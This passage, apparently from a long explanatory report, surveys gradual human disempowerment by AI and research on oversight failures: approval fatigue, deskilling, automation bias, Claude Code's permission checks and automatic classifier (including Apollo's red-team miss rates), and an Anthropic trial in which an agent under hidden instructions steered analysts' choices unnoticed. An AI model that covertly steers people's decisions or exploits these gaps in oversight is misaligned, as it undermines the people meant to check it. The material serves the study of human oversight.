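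Aguirre expects that limiting AI before it can replace people completely would prevent the worst of this. He cites economic models in which partial automation raises both productivity and wages, and wages collapse only once replacement is complete. But the models don't give a level of computing power at which a government could safely set the limit, and the average wage can rise while some occupations disappear.

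Kulveit and colleagues support limits on AI's autonomy and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more money a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. If only some countries adopted limits, the strongest economies might be those whose people had the least power.

Enforcing the limits could also concentrate power. Drago and Laine oppose putting AI under a single national or global authority because whoever ran that authority would control both the technology and much of the economy. They would rather use defensive technology, such as better computer security and screening of DNA orders, so that many people could safely have powerful AI. Aguirre's proposed agency wouldn't own the AI systems, but it would need considerable power over who could train them.

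### Aguirre's remedies

Aguirre doesn't claim that limits would be enough. He also wants a basic income or a basic stock of assets for everyone, and a culture that pays better for the work people do best, and he makes several proposals for spreading power.

One is public development, in which governments or nonprofits build AI under a charter to serve the public. His model for the nonprofits is Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. This would give people an alternative to a few large companies. He wants democratic oversight because a government that built its own AI might use it to strengthen its hold on power. He is sceptical of the more common proposal to let anyone download powerful models, because users can remove the safety measures.

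He would also give AI assistants a fiduciary duty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. An applicant's assistant could read the bank's refusal, spot a mistake and prepare an appeal, and it couldn't secretly steer her towards a lender that had paid its developer. This would help her deal with an institution that has far more computing power than she does. But it wouldn't force the bank to listen, and she would need another way to influence the rules the bank follows.

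The third proposal is shared ownership. AI companies could pay the people whose writing and other data they train on, and governments could put some tax revenue into a fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens. To match Norway's fund per person, the United States would need about $100 trillion. A smaller fund could still be worthwhile, but it would have to grow enormously before replacing most people's wages. Citizens would also depend on whoever managed the fund, which is the problem with redistribution that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

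### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who no longer earn wages can still own property. If AIs can't own property, all the income they produce goes to humans. If they can, their wages should still be low, because anyone can copy an AI worker and the copies compete for jobs, and governments can tax what they earn. He therefore expects a few people to end up with most of the power, but doesn't see why humanity as a whole would lose it. Assuming that developers learn to make AI share human goals, he guesses that humanity as a whole losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals.

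Jan Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Davidson answered that this is already true. But another defender of the paper pointed out that a worker who loses her savings today can earn more, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. In an economy without wages, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

They also disagree about whether the people at the top would keep their power. Davidson can't see why a few dozen presidents and AI executives, all with honest AI advisers, would let it slip away when they could make a deal to keep it. Kulveit thinks the heads of large institutions serve those institutions more than they direct them. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. An AI loyal to a ministry might treat its minister in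 much the same way. One reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I fought a civil war with Parliament and was executed. The example shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it's poor evidence that they won't notice the loss.

This dispute makes little difference to the outcome for most people. Davidson finds the argument much more convincing as an account of how everyone except a small elite could lose power without anybody planning a coup. The dispute does affect the remedy, because an elite would have little reason to support shared ownership unless it expected to lose its own power.

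Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that if AI were well-intentioned and better at governing, refusing its help could be a grave mistake. This is a serious objection to keeping AI a tool permanently. Someone whose child is ill would probably choose a better health service over a vote on how to run it. Kulveit responds by asking whom the AI would be loyal to. If a government's AI served the state as an institution, officials might just approve whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship.

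### Would people let it happen?

A slow loss of power should be easier to stop than a sudden one, because people can see it coming and respond. Davidson thinks this is a reason to work on faster dangers first.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related objection from sociology. He complains that in such scenarios feedback only makes things worse, as if nobody would organise, resist or change their mind. He expects conflict instead, and thinks it could begin well before AI can replace everyone, because people act on what they expect. A bank with sound finances can collapse if enough customers believe it is about to. Similarly, fear of losing their jobs could lead people to elect governments that ban the technology, or to fight over it.

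Public support for the Pro-Human AI Declaration suggests that some of this reaction has begun. Kulveit and colleagues considered resistance but expect it to weaken as AI companies gain money to influence opinion and governments gain the means to predict and suppress protests. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but he doesn't show that the people who resist would win. They would have a better chance while employers and armies still needed them.

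### Influence without work

Pensioners already have a lot of political influence without working. They vote in large numbers, many own homes or shares, and politicians are usually afraid to cut their pensions. But they aren't a perfect test, because they live in countries that depend on workers, most of whom hope to draw a pension themselves.

Ownership can help only if many people own the assets that produce new wealth. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to factory owners, because the new fortunes came from industry. Taxing fortunes made from AI may be difficult if their owners can move them abroad. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines a claim by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel that labour's share of income will fall to zero, leaving a worldwide progressive tax on capital as almost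 the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He notes that such arguments combine many separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax.

People without jobs could still vote and go to court, but someone has to carry out the result. If AI systems run the police and prisons, a court ruling against the government matters only if those systems obey the court. A constitution could require judges, officers and election officials to be human. Such a rule would be easier to adopt while governments still depended on people for labour and taxes. Those officials could refuse an unlawful order, provided they understood what the AI gave them to sign.

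## Why does supervision get harder as automation improves?

Officials who sign what an AI has drafted need to understand it, and people mostly learn to understand a job by doing it. When a machine takes over the job, the people supervising it lose that practice. If the machine rarely makes mistakes, they also find it hard to keep checking for them. Engineers noticed both problems in factories and cockpits long before language models existed.

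### The tasks left over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate everything they can. The operators are left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. When an experienced operator changes the output of an industrial process, she makes a few adjustments and it moves smoothly to the new level. A novice overshoots, and the output swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may have become a novice again. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual. She can't easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or she has misjudged her last correction.

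The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing when she takes over. According to Bainbridge, people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect the faults, which leaves nobody checking that the alarms work. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a controller keeps a leaking tank full by pumping in more water, nobody may notice the leak until the pump can't keep up.

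A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than she can, she can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge described this problem in the industrial control systems of the early 1980s, and Yudkowsky raised a similar one about superintelligent planners in 2012.

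She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors wouldn't have that experience. The same could happen at the bank. The loan officer read applications for years before the software took over, so she has some idea of what a bad refusal looks like, but her successor may never have decided an ordinary case.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and her own knowledge of control rooms. She didn't measure how large these effects were, but later researchers tried to.

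### Out of the loop

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field, until the program failed. People who had been less aware of the situation then took longer to make decisions on their own. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. It can affect even people who have kept their skills, because someone who still knows how to navigate may not know where she is.

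A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They divided a machine's work into four stages. At the bank, these would be collecting an applicant's records, estimating the risk, choosing or recommending a decision, and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

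The table gives the average correlation between the degree of automation and each result. A correlation of +1 would mean the result always rose with more automation, and −1 would mean it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
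| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

So more automation usually helped until it failed, and then made things worse. Onnasch and her colleagues compare this to felling trees, where the tallest fall the farthest. These are averages, though, and the individual experiments often disagreed. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, only five found that it fell with more automation, and two found that it rose.

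The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared systems that analyse information with systems that select an action. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers think choosing an action themselves keeps people engaged with what is happening. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks.

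Most participants in the 18 experiments were students working on simulations. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such data can predict performance there, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. Laboratory sessions are also too short to show skills fading over months or years. The meta-analysis is good evidence for a trade-off between routine performance and coping with failure, but it doesn't show how large that trade-off would be in a bank or a hospital.

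### One catch in 50 days

The bank's AI will probably never fail as obviously as an autopilot does. It will occasionally make wrong decisions, and a person has to notice them. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of its decisions a day and catches 20% of the errors.

| AI's error rate | Errors per day | Errors she catches | Errors she misses in 50 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 2 a day | 400 |
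| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 every 5 working days | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 every 50 working days | 4 |

Applicants are far better off in the last row, where four wrong decisions get past her instead of 400. Even with no reviewer, the best AI would make only five wrong decisions. People who complain that supervision has become much harder sometimes forget that results can become much better at the same time.

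She will probably pay less attention as the AI improves. With the worst AI, she finds an error twice a day, which gives her a reason to read the next file carefully, but with the best she reads 5,000 files for each error she catches. Reading a file is more active than watching a dial, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit may not apply exactly, but the 20% catch rate will probably fall. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who get so many permission requests that they stop looking closely at what they approve.

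The supervisor will come to trust the AI more than she should. Unless someone tells her about the errors she missed, she knows only about those she caught. If she catches 20% of errors, an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions seems to her to be wrong once in 5,000. If she gets tired and catches only 5%, it will seem to be wrong once in 20,000. As she checks less carefully, the AI seems more reliable, so she sees less reason to check.

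Some of this trust is justified, which makes the problem worse. Suppose she also mistakenly objects to 1% of the AI's correct decisions. When the AI is wrong one time in ten, she raises about 145 objections in 50 days, and 100 of them are right. When it is wrong one time in 1,000, she raises about 51, and only one is right. Her judgement is as good as before, but her manager would have good reason to ignore her, and she to doubt herself.

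The bank would also struggle to tell whether she was reading what she approved. A reviewer who approves everything unread catches no errors, but with the best AI, a reviewer who catches 20% of errors also has a 37% chance of catching none in 50 working days. The bank would have to wait about 150 working days before a lack of catches was strong evidence that she had stopped reading. Detecting with reasonable confidence that her catch rate had halved from 20% to 10% would take roughly 1,000 working days, or four years, and the bank would probably have replaced the AI by then. With the worst AI, detecting the same drop would take about ten days.

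The bank could plant known errors among her files to learn more quickly whether she catches mistakes. Without a test like this, her approval is very weak evidence that a decision is sound, and her clean record is very weak evidence that she is a good reviewer.

### Do doctors get worse?

A bored reviewer might start paying attention again if the errors came back, but losing the skill to catch them would be more serious. The best-known evidence that AI causes skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

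*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctor decides what to do about them. Once they had the AI, the centres used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

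Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, when they were working without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience. With the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance.

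The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The health AI researcher Venet Osmani told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might have caused the fall. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods, but the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced (more dangerous) adenomas per patient hardly changed.

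Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, they lost the habit of looking carefully more than the ability to recognise an adenoma, and they might regain that habit.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), supports this more hopeful reading. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Such polyps are easier to record than adenomas, but counting them is less well tested as a measure of quality.

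| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Norwegian study, the AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse once it was gone. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower afterwards, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. Polyp and adenoma detection are different measures, but the Norwegian results fit a small loss much better than one as large as Poland's.

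Differences between the studies could explain this. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any skill they lost may have returned. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and doctors who don't rely on AI should perform about as well without it. The inexperienced ones had spent about 17 more months in the study by the last phase, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

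Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others (2026), in which detection without AI didn't decline, though learning over time could have hidden a loss there too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. That result is a good reason to keep measuring doctors' unaided performance, but it's not yet enough to conclude that AI generally makes experienced doctors worse.

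### Do beginners learn?

Deskilling also includes never acquiring a skill, and the evidence for this is stronger because researchers can test it in randomised trials. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic trial that gave 52 mostly junior software engineers two tasks using a programming library none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

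The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would most need to supervise an AI that writes it. The group without AI made more errors during the task, and Anthropic suggests that they learned by fixing them. Bainbridge had similarly said that plant operators learn how a process works by trying things and seeing what happens.

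How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four engineers who left all the coding to it finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI. But these groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so perhaps the better learners just asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it doesn't show what anyone remembered a month later.

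Other results point the other way. In an experiment by Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), people who practised writing with an AI tool put in less effort than people who practised alone, yet wrote better cover letters in a later test without AI. One possible reason is that people can see most of what makes a finished cover letter good, so they can learn from reading it. Working code, by contrast, doesn't show the mistakes its author avoided. *Patterns of Learner-AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course* (2026) found no systematic relationship between the amount or type of students' AI use and their results on tests without it. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the students chose how to use AI.

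Evidence from working programmers is mixed too. Engineers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) described spending less effort on writing code and more on supervising what AI wrote. In a survey reported in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said that with AI they stepped through their code less and more often lost track of what it was supposed to do, but that they found and fixed bugs about as much either way. These programmers were describing their own work, and most of them presumably learned to program before they had AI.

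AI's long-term effect on people's skills is hard to see. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, while experiments that test whether people are gaining new ones are small. According to the paper, these experiments repeatedly find that AI improves people's work but leaves their later ability to work without it unchanged or lower, though the results don't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. A company could therefore do well with AI for years before discovering that its younger staff can't check the AI's work.

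### What would a tool limit prevent?

Keeping AI from acting on its own would prevent some of this. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) came close to testing that restriction directly. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with one of two AI systems. One was an agent that edited the students' code. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short explanations and generic snippets of up to five lines, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

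Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. Then everyone had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, but they started with more complete games. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot users did better. Beginners with the agent also submitted code as accurate as the experts' while understanding it less, so a teacher or employer looking only at the finished game couldn't have told them apart.

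Limiting AI to a tool also slows it to a speed people can follow. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce plans, actions and messages faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. A person who has to carry out each step herself can't fall behind in the same way, and if something goes wrong, she is more likely to know what has already happened.

But the chatbot in the student experiment was much more restricted than most Tool AI. Shen and Tamkin's assistant also left the engineers in charge of every action, and those who used it still learned less, because it would give them a complete solution. An AI could do the same under Karnofsky's rule that it may only display its answer. Learning depends mainly on how much of the thinking the person still does, and a system can take over nearly all of that thinking without editing a file.

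Karnofsky drew his line between recommending an action and carrying it out. But across Onnasch's four stages of automation, the meta-analysis found the sharpest trade-off one step earlier, between analysing information and choosing what to do. Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a safe tool, already crosses that earlier line when it highlights the best route. A stricter limit might let the bank's AI estimate an applicant's risk but not recommend a refusal, so the loan officer would have to decide herself. Even that might not be enough, since the Polish software only marked places to look and may still have made doctors look less carefully when they worked without it.

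Bainbridge also had doubts about computers that give advice. She wrote that people who follow a computer's instructions get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than people who work out what to do themselves. In one experiment she cites, people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer was extra work.

Limiting AI to being a tool would not make its errors easier to find. An adviser that is wrong once in 1,000 cases gives its user as little reason to stay alert as an agent with the same error rate. The limit gives her a chance to stop each error, but she still has to notice it.

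People may not want the limits that would help them most. Students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment said they understood their code less well when they used the agent, but preferred it because it was quick and easy to use.

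## Do people catch errors and make their own decisions when working with AI?

Health authorities often rely on people to catch an AI's mistakes. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before using them. Their review protects patients only if clinicians can resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or miss problems it doesn't flag.

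Several experiments published in 2026 tested how well people do this. In most, researchers planted errors and counted how many people caught them. In another, researchers instead measured how far an AI agent had made experts' choices for them.

### Dangerous commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before running a command. To test how well this worked, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic, 2026). Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

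Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also ran the same commands through a program that classifies each action as safe or risky, and the program blocked 89% of them.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
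| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, which is lower than their overall rate. Six is a small number, but it suggests that people tended to miss the same commands as the check, which would make adding a second safeguard less useful.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects. A programmer who could lose a year of her own work might read more closely. Counting only dangerous commands also makes the automatic check look better than it is, since a program that blocked everything would score 100%. And Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells agents meant to run for hours and permission requests interrupt them.

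Testers did much worse late in a session, which the artificial setting doesn't easily explain because it was the same throughout. But fatigue might not account for the whole drop, since testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

Anthropic's data from ordinary use fit the experiment. Users approve 97% of permission requests, which proves little by itself because most commands are safe and even a perfect reviewer would approve those. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan describes what Claude would do, so a user can compare it with what she wanted. To judge a single command, she may have to work out what a line of code will do to files she has never opened. The rejections suggest that people are still making decisions at the planning stage, though they don't show that users are good at finding flaws in plans.

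Sixty-two percent of users had also turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands at some point, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### Automatic approval

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that most Claude apps would follow. With the check on, Claude no longer asks the user before taking actions that look safe. If the check blocks an action, Claude tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions.

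On Feng and colleagues' scale, this moves the user from approver towards observer. She may not lose much control, because someone who catches one dangerous command in seven had little to begin with. She could gain some if she spends the time reading plans and results instead. But Anthropic now largely decides what counts as dangerous, though companies can add their own rules.

The arrangement resembles the guardrail that Bengio and his colleagues proposed, in which one AI estimates whether another's action would do harm. But when the safety lab Apollo Research tested the automatic check with deliberately difficult examples, it missed 12% of them, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those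 with manual approval. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their mode and may have been doing different work in each.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to "production infrastructure", the systems a company's customers or staff depend on. Someone who has let the check handle everything else will have very little recent practice at reviewing.

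### A diagnostic aid that stops working

A trial of 48 physicians who used an AI to classify heart sounds, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether people do better when the AI fails often enough to make them suspicious. The governance writer Mark Neely describes it in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026). As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, 50%, and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

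The physicians didn't simply accept whatever the AI told them. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so their accuracy of 58% means they rejected its answer at least 58% of the time, though still not often enough. When the AI was right 90% of the time, they overrode it too often and would have done better to accept every answer.

Only six of the 48 physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked. Many must have rejected one answer after another without concluding that the system was broken. If they treated each wrong answer as an isolated mistake, they had no reason to distrust the next one.

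One group of physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This approach, called cognitive forcing, is often recommended as a remedy for automation bias, but it didn't improve performance. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The trial is too small to establish that judging first does harm, but the result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that changing the order of work would solve the problem. Perhaps forming a view first does little to protect physicians who aren't confident enough in that view to keep it.

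The trial tested one skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. Its AI went from 90% reliable to completely wrong in one sitting, which real systems rarely do. A sudden failure like that should have been easier to notice than a gradual one, but physicians in a clinic would also have had other information about each patient and colleagues to ask. Neely doubts that a credit officer approving an AI agent's output 50 times a day would do better than these physicians. That is a guess, though the credit officer would have even less to alert her if the bank's AI got slightly worse over a year.

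### Scores that are too harsh

The physicians knew that their advice came from a machine. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether that matters by giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labeled as coming from a human or from AI. The experts could then change the score, and the researchers measured the gap between each expert's revised score and an objective rating of the work.

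When the score was too harsh, the gap left after the experts' corrections was 22% larger if the score was labeled as coming from AI. For example, if the experts left a student five points short of the right mark when they thought a person had given the score, they would leave the student about six points short when they thought an AI had. When the score was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference.

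The experts were therefore not deferring to AI in general. Goulas and colleagues found that in the harsh case, experts attributed more ability and responsibility to the AI, and that these attributions explained over half of the effect. Experts may take a severe mark as a sign of a strict and competent examiner. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers randomised the labels but not what the experts thought of the AI.

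The teachers said they distrusted AI, but their distrust didn't protect the students from its harsh grading mistakes either (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*). This should worry anyone who relies on sceptical staff to correct an AI's decisions. If lending works the same way, a loan officer might correct an AI's overly generous decisions as readily as a colleague's but overturn fewer of its wrongful refusals. The bank would probably find out about the bad loans but might never learn that it had turned away good applicants.

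The experiment measures the effect of a label, which explains only some missed errors. Experts can also leave a human colleague's mistakes uncorrected. One of the researchers told Monash University, in *AI blind spot* (2026), that people tend to assume human oversight works without testing it.

### When does overriding the AI help?

A person who disagrees with an AI can make the result better or worse. Suppose the bank's AI makes the right decision on 900 of 1,000 applications, and the loan officer, working alone, would be right on 800. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results will look like this:

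| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 720 | 80 |
| Officer wrong | 180 | 20 |

She and the AI disagree about 260 applications, and she is right about only 80 of them. If she overrides the AI every time they disagree, she fixes 80 decisions but makes 180 correct ones wrong. The bank would then have paid her to reduce its correct decisions from 900 to 800.

Now suppose she overrides the AI only in the 50 cases where she feels surest, and is right in 35. She fixes 35 decisions and spoils 15, so the total rises to 920. She is still less accurate overall than the AI, but together they are more accurate than either one alone. In general, overriding improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than the AI *in the cases where she overrides it*. When there are only two possible answers, she has to be right in more than half of those cases.

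This gets harder as the AI improves. In the earlier example of an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the reviewer raised about 51 objections in 50 days and was right about one of them. A bank that reversed every decision she objected to would correct one error and introduce about 50. If someone only took a second look at those decisions, that would take some time but might do no harm.

An accuracy score also counts every mistake equally, even when one kind is far worse than another. If stopping a safe command costs a programmer $2 in lost time, and running a dangerous one costs $20,000, she should stop any command with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous. Nearly all of her objections could be wrong and she would still save money. So an off-switch can be worth giving to a person even if she is no more accurate than the machine, provided that stopping costs little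 and the potential harm is large.

### Do people and AI make good teams?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in *Nature Human Behaviour*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text and images.

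The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023 and mostly tested systems much weaker than today's, so their averages are a poor guide to current AI. But a human partner tended to reduce accuracy on tasks where the AI was better than people, which is discouraging for human oversight because AI is now better than people at many more tasks.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which professional radiologists assessed cases with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved their performance, but the AI's predictions didn't on average.

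The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. To see why the second is a mistake, suppose a disease is equally likely to be present or absent. A radiologist sees a shadow on the scan and puts the chance at 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. The AI also estimates 70%. If the two estimates were independent, she should multiply the odds, which gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. But if the AI's estimate was based on the same shadow, it adds almost no information, and she should stay near 70%.

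In the heart-sound trial, the same physicians showed automation bias and also gave the AI too little weight. People can distrust a machine in general and still accept its answer when it's wrong. To combine their judgement with the AI's, they need to know *when* it is likely to be wrong, not just how much to trust it overall.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to both. That would conflict with the recommendation that clinicians approve every AI output. Radiologists would have more agency in the cases they received than they do under routine approval, because they would form their own view and their decision would stand. But no radiologist would make any decision in the cases given to the AI alone. The hospital would also need a good rule for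 assigning cases, and whoever wrote it would have a lot of power over patients' care.

People and AI may work better together when an expert can break the work into pieces. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals who used an AI agent to take a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often split up the task and checked the agent's work, and they completed less as a result. An employer who looked only at how much each person finished would have preferred the ones who checked least. With only 20 participants, these findings are suggestive at best.

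### Choices with more than one good answer

All of these studies depend on the experimenters knowing the right answer, but many professional decisions don't have one. An economist choosing between two reasonable methods, or a manager choosing between two reasonable strategies, relies on her experience and values. If an AI makes that choice for her, there is no error for anyone to catch.

In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial of such choices, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, worked with Claude Code for about an hour. Each analyst estimated how much an advice service raised productivity at a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend the service to all the cooperative's farms or discontinue it.

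*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that analysts faced before reaching a recommendation. They could measure the crop per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. They could compare how productive the farms were, with statistical adjustments, or how much their productivity had changed. They could assess every member farm or only those that had enrolled. When averaging, they could count each farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

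A coin flip secretly determined which side of each choice an analyst's agent would favour, and another flip did the same for the final recommendation. Under hidden instructions, the agent was to argue honestly for its side, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected any of this, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

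Across four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%. About 86% of analysts therefore chose a given option when the agent favoured it, compared with about 14% when the agent opposed it. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, this 72-point difference means that the coin flip that set the agent's side determined about 72% of the decisions.

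Analysts often put up little resistance to the agent because they hadn't formed a view. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But even among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much less clear. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy if their agent favoured it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). With only 50 participants, the true effect could be zero or fairly large.

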